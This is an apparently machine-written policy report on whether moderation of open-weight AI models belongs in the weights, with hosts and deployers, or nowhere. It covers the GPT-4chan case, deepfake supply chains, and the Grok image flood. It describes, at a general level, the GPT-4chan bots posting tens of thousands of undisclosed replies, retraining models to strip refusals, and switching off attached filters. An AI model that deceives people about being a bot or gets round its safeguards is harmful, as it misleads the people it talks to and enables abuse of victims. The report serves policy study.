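# Offensive outputs from open AI models: should moderation sit in the model, with hosts and deployers, or nowhere?

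## Open models, offensive outputs and the places where moderation can act

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on a private computer, alter and pass on. The developer can neither monitor this nor take the model back. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and people reach it through a website or an app, where the owner can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Both kinds can produce offensive outputs, meaning text, images or video that insult, degrade or sexualise people. Moderation is the effort to limit such outputs. A closed model's owner can do most of it alone, but no single party can do so for an open model. People disagree about whether moderating open models is the job of the developer, the sites and companies that pass the model on, or nobody.

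### GPT-4chan

Most of the arguments came up in June 2022, over a model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, took GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are routine there. Mellor (2022) reported in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* that the training set, which other researchers had already published, held about 134.5 million posts made over three and a half years.

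Kilcher then connected the model to the board. One bot posted for 48 hours under the flag of the Seychelles, and nine more joined it for the second 24. According to The Next Web, the bots wrote over 15,000 replies on that second day, more than a tenth of everything on /pol/. After some changes, Kilcher ran them for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads. He did not disclose that a program was writing them. Some users suspected a bot and others a government team. A run of empty replies gave the bots away. Real users often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not attach a picture.

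On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case, and its staff improvised. They first left the model up on condition that its page carried warnings and the browser demo was off. Days later they hurriedly added a gate that restricted access, and soon afterwards blocked downloads completely. By then, Andrey Kurenkov wrote in the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022), people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and several had put copies on other sites.

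Stanford academics Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement on 21 June condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) reports that the statement had 360 signatories by 5 July, most of them from universities and technology companies. Liang granted that there are good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but objected that this deployment had none of them.

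Other critics were more concerned that anyone could download the model. In *Decision to Post*, the first thread on the model's discussion page, KCramer asked why anyone would let a model make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, replied that there was nothing wrong with building such a model and testing it. Her "main concern" was that it was available to anyone. She wanted a registration system like those medical researchers use for sensitive data, where applicants describe their project and sign an agreement.

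Kilcher answered by asking for a concrete instance of harm from access to GPT-4chan that nobody could have caused with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a simple list of swear words. His question was about what is now called marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and older tools already make possible. Kilcher said in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) that his critics had shown "zero instances of actual harm". Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher, objected in the same article that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it. Kurenkov acknowledged that others could have started from GPT-J, but replied that Kilcher had saved them the work of training it. Kilcher pointed out in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022) that he had kept back the code for the bots, which was the harder part to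 engineer.

Neither side could settle this with evidence. The critics identified no victim, but nobody was in a position to find one, because anyone who ran a copy did so on a machine that outsiders could not see. Kilcher's question was fair, but the open release made it almost impossible to answer.

Hugging Face could not have prevented any of the 30,000 posts, because the bots had finished before the weights went up. Kilcher was running the model himself, so 4chan was the only other party that could have stopped the posts from reaching the board's readers. By his own account, it did block him at some point.

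Blocking the model also had a drawback, though people disagreed about how serious it was. Kilcher and Hugging Face's chief executive both cited a truthfulness benchmark on which GPT-4chan had beaten better-known models. Kurenkov thought little of this result because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test, so a model that had forgotten some common misconceptions and answered more randomly would score higher. Vee, however, thought Kilcher had made a compelling point about a weak benchmark. In a second thread, *Conditions for availability*, ykilcher asked what he could do to get the model restored. Hugging Face's staff refused because they could find no licence or gate that would limit it to research use.

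### Weights, further training and release

A language model predicts which text is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. Fine-tuning continues this training on new material. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training because the model has already learned grammar and general knowledge. GPT-J could write fluent English before Kilcher fine-tuned it, and training on the /pol/ posts changed its subjects and tone. The project took him about three months.

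He could do this because EleutherAI had published GPT-J's weights. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, was closed, and its owner OpenAI had put guardrails on it. Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student behind the first thread, told Vice that Kilcher had to use GPT-J for this reason. She herself found the guardrails annoying and thought they distorted her results.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers often call open-weight models "open source", although most of these models come without their training data or training code. They also stress that an owner can open a closed model at any time but nobody can reverse the release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can no longer do with a downloaded copy: monitor its use, limit the volume of requests, revoke access, update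 the safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model.

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

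Users can often get offensive outputs from closed models too, with well-chosen prompts. Open release is useful because of the same properties that worry its critics. Researchers can inspect the weights, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model to their needs when its developer would never have done so.

### Three kinds of offensive output

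The word "offensive" covers material that differs a great deal, both in law and in what is wrong with it.

Slurs, insults, crude fiction and much of what GPT-4chan wrote are lawful in many countries, though hate speech laws vary. Hateful text also has legitimate uses. Kurenkov lists four research projects that generated it to train better detectors, though none released a model built to produce it. Anyone who wants to block this material has to decide which words and topics count, and every choice also blocks something innocent. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) gives the example of Midjourney, an image service that temporarily banned terms for the human reproductive system, so a user who typed "cervix" got no picture.

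Intimate images depend on context in a stricter sense. A sexual picture of an adult may be acceptable to everyone involved, but it is abuse if the person in it did not agree, and is then usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and Roberts, 2024), a report for the US standards body NIST, includes digital depictions of the body of any identifiable individual, so a convincing fake counts as well as a leaked photograph. An image does not show whether the person in it consented, so a model asked to undress someone in a photograph cannot check. A developer can make the model refuse all such requests, which also stops the rare legitimate one, or can leave the judgement to someone who knows more.

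Moderating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) requires no such judgement, because it is illegal regardless of who makes it or why. The term includes AI-generated images, although countries differ on how they treat images of wholly invented children. A filter can therefore block CSAM without knowing anything about the user.

A single rule for all offensive outputs would therefore fit badly. A limit set before release, when nobody knows who will use the model or why, suits CSAM well. It suits NCII only if one accepts some wrong refusals. It is most disputable for lawful insults and fiction, where harm often depends on the reader's or writer's purpose.

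### The chain from training data to user

Moderation can act at seven points between the training set and the person who types the prompt. The table lists them in order, where "at home" means on the user's own computer with a downloaded copy of the model.

| Point | Who controls it | What that party can see | Can a person running the model at home bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and whoever compiled the data | The text and images in the set, but no users yet | Only by further training on the missing material |
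| Refusal training | The developer | The model's answers to test prompts before release | Yes, by further training or by downloading an altered copy |
| Attached filter | Whoever runs the model | Every prompt or output that passes through it | Yes, by switching it off |
| Host | The site that stores the model | Uploads, descriptions, download counts and complaints; prompts and outputs only if the site also runs the model | Yes, once they have a copy from there or elsewhere |
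| Deployer | The company behind an app or service | Accounts, prompts and outputs | Yes, because they never use the service |
| Content platform | The social network or forum | The finished post and the account behind it, but seldom the prompt or the model | Yes, for private use or by posting elsewhere; not for posts that the platform detects |
| User | The person who writes the prompt | Everything | There is nothing to bypass except the law |

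Training-data filtering means removing unwanted material before training, so that the model never learns to produce it well. For CSAM, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the product of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, recommends comparing training images with databases of known abuse material. It also recommends keeping pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, to reduce the risk that people could use the model to generate abuse images. A home user cannot simply switch this filtering off, and has to find suitable data and train the model on it to add the missing ability. The protection this gives varies with the material. It was weak for hateful text in 2022, when a ready-made set of 4chan posts was free to download.

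Refusal training comes after the main training run and teaches the model to decline certain requests. Unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress an ability the model already has, also happens at this stage. Both change the weights, so every copy of the model includes them, but a user who can retrain the model can also remove them. Most users could not do this, but they do not need to, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse and colleagues describe. People often call these modified models "uncensored".

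An attached filter is a separate classifier that checks prompts or outputs without changing the model's weights. *PRISM* (2024) argues for this design because a separate module is easier for developers to adapt than a model is to retrain, and less brittle than training the model to avoid unwanted outputs. This is an advantage on a company's servers, but on a home computer the user is also the operator, and Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in 2022, came with a filter that users could remove.

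Hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for image models, can run a model for visitors or only supply the file. When a host runs the model, it can see how visitors use it and enforce its terms directly. When it only supplies the file, monitoring may be infeasible, according to Partnership on AI's report, which leaves the host to act on complaints and make bad models harder to find. Enforcement also depends on user accounts, so it reaches people who upload models better than those who download them. Still, a host can recognise a model built to produce sexual images of one named person, which the developer of the original model had no chance of seeing.

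A deployer, which offers a model to the public through an app or service, has most of the powers that the developer of an open model gave up. It can add filters that suit its users, watch for abuse and ban people, whether the model is open or closed. A children's homework app and a service for adult fiction can therefore run the same weights under different rules. But the people most determined to make abusive images have an obvious reason to avoid deployers that moderate well.

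Content platforms act last and on the widest range of material, since they can remove a post whatever tool produced it. They may also hear from the victim, which matters for NCII because the victim knows there was no consent. Platforms have more difficulty identifying an image's origin when it comes from an open model. A closed service can put a hidden mark in each image it generates, but a home user can run an open model without any marking step, as Tse and colleagues note. Platforms also cannot act on images that people keep to themselves or share in private chats.

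The last party is the user, who decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. At this stage, responsibility in the GPT-4chan case seems to lie simply with Kilcher, who trained the model, ran the bots and published the weights. Vee asked whether others were responsible too. Anonymous posters wrote the language, academics collected it, and other groups built and shared the tools, and most people would call each of these actions harmless or even helpful.

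### Where the three positions part

Some people want developers to build limits into the weights, through the choice of training data and later training, because only those limits go wherever the model goes. Others would leave moderation to hosts and deployers, with content platforms as a backstop, because these parties can see how people use a model and take context into account. A third group would leave models unmoderated and let the law deal with anyone who uses one to commit an offence, because they see a model as a tool. One commenter compared GPT-4chan to a knife.

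The first two views are compatible, and many developers already combine safeguards at several stages, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. But combining them leaves open who should do most of the work and who should be legally liable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for instance, proposes making commercial distributors, hosts and cloud providers liable for foreseeable harm from models without adequate safeguards.

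Part of the disagreement is about values, above all how much lawful but ugly expression a developer or a company should be able to prevent. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. How much offensive material would people still make with closed models or older software if developers stopped releasing weights? Do limits built into a model still work after people retrain it, and how many legitimate requests do they block? Do hosts, deployers and platforms use the powers they have? When someone makes an illegal image at home, who else can be held legally responsible?

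## The case for moderation inside the model

A developer can change an open model only until the first download, but whatever it does to the weights by then goes out with every copy. People who want moderation inside the model start from this fact. They do not claim that the limits would be perfect. Stephen Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to AI safety researchers, is one of the position's main advocates, and he says that enough work can undo any safeguard in the weights. His talk and the papers he has co-written support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

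1. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
2. Anyone with a copy can run it in private, where no host, deployer or platform can moderate it.
3. Few developers make capable models and almost everyone else builds on theirs, so a developer's precautions reach a great many users.
4. Some content is wrong in any context, so a developer can rule it out without knowing who will use the model or why.
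5. Limits in the weights make this content harder to produce, even if a skilled user can eventually remove them.
6. Developers should therefore limit what the weights can do before they release them.

Some ways of building limits into a model make abuse harder than others do. Casper reported that removing hazardous biology from the training data made a language model about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as earlier methods did. Developers apply those earlier methods after the main training run, and retraining usually undoes them within a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at most. The experiment did not cover sexual images or hate speech.

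### Release as a one-way step

Companies that publish weights describe the problem much as their critics do. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain the two models to bypass refusals, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Hosts cannot undo a release either. In May 2025 Civitai banned models built to imitate real people, and users responded by archiving more than 5,000 of them and uploading them to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people use open video models to make sexual deepfakes.

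The developer of an open model cannot correct mistakes after release, so advocates of this position put great weight on testing beforehand. Testers usually examine a closed model by typing prompts into it, but they need to retrain an open model as well, because an abuser can. Kamachee and colleagues also suggest releasing models in stages, with a beta test or a period in which outsiders can fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. The developer can then see what people attempt while it can still respond.

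The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, has found that offenders prefer open models for making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its explanation, quoted by Casper, is that the models work offline on the offender's own device, where others have little or no chance to moderate or detect the images. Kamachee and colleagues consider terms of use effectively unenforceable once people have the model's weights, so licences help little.

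Casper also told his audience that a search on Hugging Face finds about 7,000 models that users have retrained to remove their safeguards. He presented this as a sign of danger. It also suggests that refusals trained into a model's weights are easy to remove, since many of the original models had them. Casper was more encouraged by the results of filtering training data.

### A few developers, many users

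Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain for deepfakes that runs from model developers to hosts, people who modify models, apps, and finally the sites where deepfakes spread. They call developers and hosts the critical bottlenecks in this chain. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 adapters on its site in 2024. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes what a model produces. It doesn't work without a base model, and few organisations can train one.

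To measure this concentration, they took ten families of open video models, each with over 10,000 downloads in the previous month on Hugging Face as of October 2025. They counted search results for each on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Two families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, drew 86% of the results on the three forums for sexual content. Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the models for sexual content on Civitai and the archive, and for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai.

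Search results are a rough measure, and the count includes lawful pornography, which the study used as a proxy for abuse. Wan 2.x also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos on Civitai, so its share of the explicit ones mostly reflects its general popularity. This hardly weakens the bottleneck argument, because Alibaba's decisions about one model family still affected most of the explicit videos on the site.

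Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm if they train realistic video models without effective filtering, leave out later safeguards and publish the weights. They also blame hosts that do not look for and remove abusive models. The bottleneck argument therefore supports moderation by hosts too. Moderation by developers has the advantage that the limits are already in the copies people keep on their own computers.

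The leading open language models also come from a few developers. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it compared Ergo with six open-weight rivals. But generating hateful text does not require a leading model. GPT-J was good enough for Kilcher in 2022, and people who have copies of it can still run them.

### Content that no context excuses

*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, distinguishes two aims that developers often pursue together. Alignment makes a model behave as people want, which often depends on context and their preferences. Capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when a user tries to get around them. CSAM is the clearest candidate for a hard limit because it is illegal whoever makes it.

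In practice, the limit has to cover more than the forbidden material. Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image models, removes known CSAM from its training data, along with several categories of nude and pornographic images. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that a model could otherwise combine features of lawful pictures into an unlawful one. So even a rule that can be applied without knowing the context can deprive lawful users of a model that is good at adult nudity.

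### What developers say about their reasons

Black Forest Labs, like OpenAI, says one reason to act early is that releasing an open model can't be undone. It filters its training data and retrains its models to suppress sexual images of real people and children, whether the user starts from a text prompt or an uploaded photograph. This is meant to increase the expertise, data and computing power an abuser needs, though the company does not expect it to stop everyone.

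The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack its FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts. People then judged whether the results were potential NCII or CSAM. The five FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models, and the company's later training had cut failures by 77 to 98% from earlier versions. The company published these figures about its own product as relative failure rates. It acknowledged that the tests did not measure the effects of retraining by others, which is the main threat to an open model. By July 2026 Black Forest Labs (2026) had released a successor, FLUX 3.

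OpenAI describes the limits in gpt-oss as defaults. It filtered harmful material, especially on biological weapons, from the training data and taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests. It expected other companies to add their own safeguards. OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, but to look for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, not to test how easily the model would produce hateful or sexual text.

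### What developers report

Few developers of video models say anything comparable. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten model families they studied for precautions against sexual misuse, and wrote to all the developers. Only the makers of CogVideoX replied, and their reply was brief.

| Precaution | Families with any mention, out of ten | What the developers disclosed |
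|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from training data | 2 | One sentence for Wan 2.x; an email without details for CogVideoX |
| Later training to suppress sexual output or resist tampering | 0 | Nothing |
| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | 2 | A longer passage for Cosmos; an email without details for CogVideoX |
| Repeating such tests after further training | 0 | Nothing |
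| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | Nothing |
| Prohibiting NCII in the licence | 5 | Between one sentence and two sections |

The most common precaution was a licence term, which does not change the model's weights. Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the search covered only English documents. Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ten most downloaded families of open language models from 2025. Developers of six families reported safety-related choices of training data, only gpt-oss came with tests of harmful retraining, and no developer reported training designed to resist such retraining.

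Advocates of moderation inside the model can fairly say that most developers have given no sign of seriously trying it. But that also leaves advocates without evidence that it works. Alibaba says it filtered all of Wan's training data for sexual content, yet people still made most of Civitai's explicit videos with Wan. The filter may have been weak, or users may have retrained the model to produce sexual content. Alibaba did not answer the researchers' questions, so nobody outside the company can tell which.

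### Is the cat out of the bag?

Even if one developer does everything right, people who want to make sexual deepfakes can still use Wan 2.x or Stable Video Diffusion, which they may already have on their computers. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, meaning that one company's precautions achieve nothing if another takes none. Competition makes the problem worse. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests.

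Developers use a version of this argument. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It decided the model would not, because existing open models came close on most tests. Black Forest Labs had its competitors' models tested, partly to make the same kind of comparison. Each decision may be reasonable, but every release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could each add a little risk and together add a lot. Petropoulos and colleagues call this standard of comparison a moving target.

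Kamachee and colleagues reply that the objection ignores harm reduction, the idea that reducing harm can be worthwhile even without ending it. Someone who has to collect pictures and retrain a model is more likely to give up than someone who only has to type a sentence. Small obstacles at several developers and hosts can add up. Early choices also matter, because people write guides and build add-ons for the first tools that work well, and later users tend to adopt those tools.

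The history of faked nude photographs supports the point about effort. People could make them in Photoshop long before 2022, but it took time and skill. Abuse surged once image models, and the simple apps others built around them, made it quick.

A careful developer today can make only its own model harder to abuse. This prevents roughly the harm that people could have done with an unrestricted version of that model but can't do with the best unrestricted alternative. That amount can be large when quality is improving fast, as it was for video in 2025, because abusers who can't use the new models have to settle for worse results from older ones. For crude insults it is close to zero, since older models already write them fluently.

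It is unclear how quickly old models lose their appeal. Stable Video Diffusion, from 2023, accounted for only 8% of the models for sexual content on Civitai and its archive. But it drew more search results than the newer Wan 2.x on the Reddit forums for sexual content, though some of those results may be old posts. An earlier case suggests that an old model can keep its appeal when its successor is filtered. Users who wanted sexual images abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer had filtered its training data, while the unfiltered version 1 was still available.

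The reply does show that a careful developer achieves something. The developer's limits deter people who would not go to much trouble, and they keep the newest capabilities from some of the others. The small number of developers made the bottleneck argument attractive, but one capable, unrestricted release can supply everyone who wants it. By Black Forest Labs' own figures, someone who can't get what they want from FLUX.2 can turn to a competitor whose safeguards fail more than ten times as often. The case for limits in the weights is therefore much stronger as a rule for all leading developers than as advice to one.

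### When safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), reject moderation inside the model. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things, largely because a model lacks information about the context in which people will use its output.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepted a number of their points but not the general rule. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the system around it or in the setting where people use it. Choosing the best place for each takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that exclude either option do not help.

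This claim is easier to defend than the full argument for moderation inside the model, because it can hold even if others do most of the moderation and a determined attacker can defeat the developers' limits. *Position* reaches a compatible conclusion on technical grounds, that developers should combine controls on the training data, the weights and the running system because each fails in its own way.

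By O'Keefe's standard, CSAM is a good candidate for limits in the weights, but hateful text is a poor one because so much depends on context. Limits on hateful text are also less likely to work. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing experiments that filtering training data can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

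## The case for moderation by hosts and deployers

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. They think developers may be able to block the tricks people use to get past refusals. Their concern is misuse that needs no tricks, because the harm depends on facts that never reach the model. They would therefore object to relying on limits inside a model even if nobody could remove them.

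### The missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails for a particular target. But the email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the model never receives. A marketing department could ask for much the same text, so a developer who wanted to rule out phishing would have to make the model refuse to write emails.

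If an honest user and a dishonest one send the same prompt, the model has no basis for treating them differently. The developer has to choose one policy for both. Narayanan and Kapoor do not put this in symbols, but a little arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a certain request mean harm, that each harmful answer does damage *H*, and that each refusal of a legitimate request costs *R*. Refusing everyone does less damage than answering everyone if

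*pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*.

If one request in a thousand is harmful, refusal makes sense only when a harmful answer does more than 999 times the damage of a wrong refusal. Better judgement inside the model would not help, because the harmful request reads the same as the harmless ones. In an earlier essay, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar compared the moral perception of well-trained models to that of a very good doctoral student in philosophy. Even that student could not tell from the request alone that an email was meant for phishing.

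The argument carries over to offensive outputs:

| Request | Legitimate use | Harmful use | Who may know the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence containing a racial slur | A news report quotes what a defendant shouted | The user sends it to a neighbour | The newsroom that runs the tool, or the neighbour |
| A hateful speech for a novel's villain | The speech stays in the novel | The user posts it as a political statement | The platform where it appears |
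| A nude picture of a real adult | The person agreed to it | The person did not agree | The person in the picture |

A prompt can include some of this context. A journalist might paste in the whole article, and a model could then identify the slur as a quotation. But anyone can claim to be a journalist or a novelist, and even when a novelist's claim is true, the villain's lines can still end up on a forum. Consent is the hardest case, since no prompt can establish it.

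Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to toxicity. When a chatbot insults someone who asked for a recipe, the failure is clear without more context. GPT-3 would produce offensive stereotypes if a user merely typed "Two Muslims walked into a". Narayanan and his co-authors believe companies could not have offered such a model to the general public, and they credit later training with largely solving the problem. So refusal training still protects people who never wanted offensive material.

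A developer could try to supply the missing facts by giving the model access to the user's messages and files. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Such access would violate the security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, and would create new ways to steal personal data. It also would not work with an open model run at home, because the user decides what the model receives.

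### The exceptions

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They consider AI-generated CSAM wrong regardless of how it is used, and they call training models to refuse requests for it important. In the inequality above, *p* is 1 for these requests, none of which is legitimate. They also except copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

They originally listed NCII as an exception too, but withdrew it after a reader on Twitter pointed out that a model cannot know whether there was consent. Their correction calls NCII an excellent example of their general rule. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worth the tradeoff, unlike a refusal to write emails. A fake nude can greatly harm the person in it, while a user who cannot get a legitimate one loses comparatively little.

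The correction therefore changed their reasoning more than their practical advice. It also limits the argument from missing context, because a developer who doesn't know the context may still do better to refuse everyone if the harm is bad enough and the lost uses are minor. The argument is strongest for lawful but offensive text, which novelists, historians and people who train hate speech detectors all have reason to request. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers can try to enforce a ban on nudity in the model "at least for closed models", a qualification that matters here because this report is about open models.

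### Who should act instead

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend countering phishing with email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. The equivalent for offensive outputs is moderation on the social networks and forums where people post them.

They would also require anyone who hosts a model, closed or open, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This is feasible for a company that runs the model for its users, since it can examine an account's whole history. A single request for a cruel message about a classmate might come from someone writing a play, but sixty such messages about the same girl, each in a different pupil's voice, look like a harassment campaign. Human reviewers can take time to study such a pattern and can use outside evidence, such as whether the messages have appeared on a social network.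 To do this, the company has to keep and read people's prompts, which intrudes on their privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to tell how well such monitoring worked.

Supporters of this approach assign duties using the least-cost avoider principle from the economic analysis of accident law. It gives the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can do so at the least expense. An email provider already scans messages, so it can stop phishing more easily than a developer who would have to severely limit its model. The company behind an app that makes fake nude images from people's photographs can turn that function off, while each victim would have to search the internet for copies.

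The principle does not always favour moderation outside the model. The Knight Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, also reports the view that developers can prevent some harmful outputs most efficiently. Removing abuse images from one training set is surely less work than searching every forum for the images that models trained on them produce. Where moderation should sit depends on the material and on whether the party that can act with the least effort can stop the harm.

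It may also be unfair to make whoever can act most cheaply pay the whole cost. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society, and they think developers, who profit from beneficial uses, have a moral duty to share it. In the Knight Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), they had suggested that AI companies could fund services like Stop NCII, a Facebook-funded service that helps victims get intimate images removed from several platforms, or that governments could tax the companies more.

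### What a deployer can add

Narayanan and colleagues point out that most people use finished products and lack the time and skill to install and alter an open model. A company that offers a product can remove risky settings and monitor its users, and app stores could require such monitoring. The company also knows more about its users than the model's developer did. When a newspaper's staff ask a tool built for them to quote a slur, almost none of the requests are harmful. A larger share will be harmful in a chat app for teenagers, so refusal makes more sense there.

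Traditional safety engineering already assesses a product in the setting where people will use it, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. The same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it may touch frail people, and a reliable off switch in a factory, where it mostly endangers maintenance staff. One of the three researchers advised on an electric car motor that different manufacturers might mount in different places, and found it harder to assess for every possible arrangement than for one actual car. But they also note that assessing a product in its setting requires knowledge of its design. A deployer of an open model has the weights but usually lacks the training data, so it still depends on what the developer chooses to disclose.

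Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, reached a similar view in *LLMs are computing platforms*. He treated base models, which have not been further trained as chatbots, as infrastructure, and agreed that safety work belongs in the application, where problems are easier to foresee. He worried less about a hacker generating hate speech at home than about a product saying awful things to children. However, he thought it acceptable to make deployers responsible for filtering only "for now", and expected that view to stop holding as models became more powerful and cheaper to run. Somewhat to his own surprise, he predicted that companies would keep the strongest base models behind their own services and release chat models with moderately heavy filters.

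In practice, deployers are not always free to fit the rules to their audience. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes cloud platforms that add their own filters to another company's model. A request must then satisfy both sets of rules, and the app's developer cannot adjust the platform's filter or appeal against it. A publisher of crime fiction could therefore face the same crude refusals that moderation outside the model was meant to avoid.

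The same paper warns that much academic work assumes cooperative deployers. Around the start of 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on his social network X in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% were probably sexualised images of women. The same company controlled the chatbot and the platform, and Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, said in Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* that it could simply have disabled the feature. That power is only useful if the deployer is willing to use it or someone can force it to.

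### Why hosts are hard to govern

Moderation is harder for a site that distributes models than for a company that runs one. Gorwa and Veale, who documented Hugging Face's improvised response to GPT-4chan, call it one of the trickiest problems in platform governance so far. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that an AI model can both "contain" content and be an open-ended tool.

A photo-sharing site can look at a photograph and decide whether to remove it, but a model file has no output to review until someone runs it. Some models can reproduce parts of their training data almost exactly, and an adapter trained on pictures of one woman in effect stores her likeness. A host could reasonably treat such a file as it would treat an upload of her pictures. But the same adapter can show her in a business suit or in a pornographic scene, depending on the prompt. In that respect it is more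 like a camera, and the host has to guess how people will use it.

A host's rules about displayed content can fail to cover the models it distributes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of models that imitate real people, found that Civitai's policy on real people focused on what visitors could see, such as example images. Unlike Hugging Face's policy, it did not explicitly prohibit models that depict identifiable people without their consent. An uploader could therefore choose innocent example images for a model that others would download to make pornography. Rules about the models themselves can prohibit too much, since almost any capable image model can produce something abusive.

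Gorwa and Veale identify four practices that the industry has developed, all of which they consider important but limited:

- Licences tell responsible companies which uses the developer will accept, though they are hard to enforce against anyone else.
- Access and use restrictions let a host ask who wants a model and why. Anyone who passes the check can give the file to others.
- Automated moderation scans uploads for signs of abuse. It can find an adapter labelled with an actress's name far more easily than one with a meaningless title.
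- Open policy development means drafting the rules in public, with comments from users. This may make the rules clearer and more acceptable, but someone still has to apply them.

They want hosts to put more resources into this work and become a "careful, fair, and proportionate" point of access for regulators. Hugging Face, the largest host, may soon find this easier to fund. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an announcement by the chip maker Nvidia that it would acquire Hugging Face.

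Hugging Face also runs some models in the browser. As *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) points out, the site provides the interface but does not control the model, so it is hard to say who has the duties that the EU's AI Act gives to providers and deployers.

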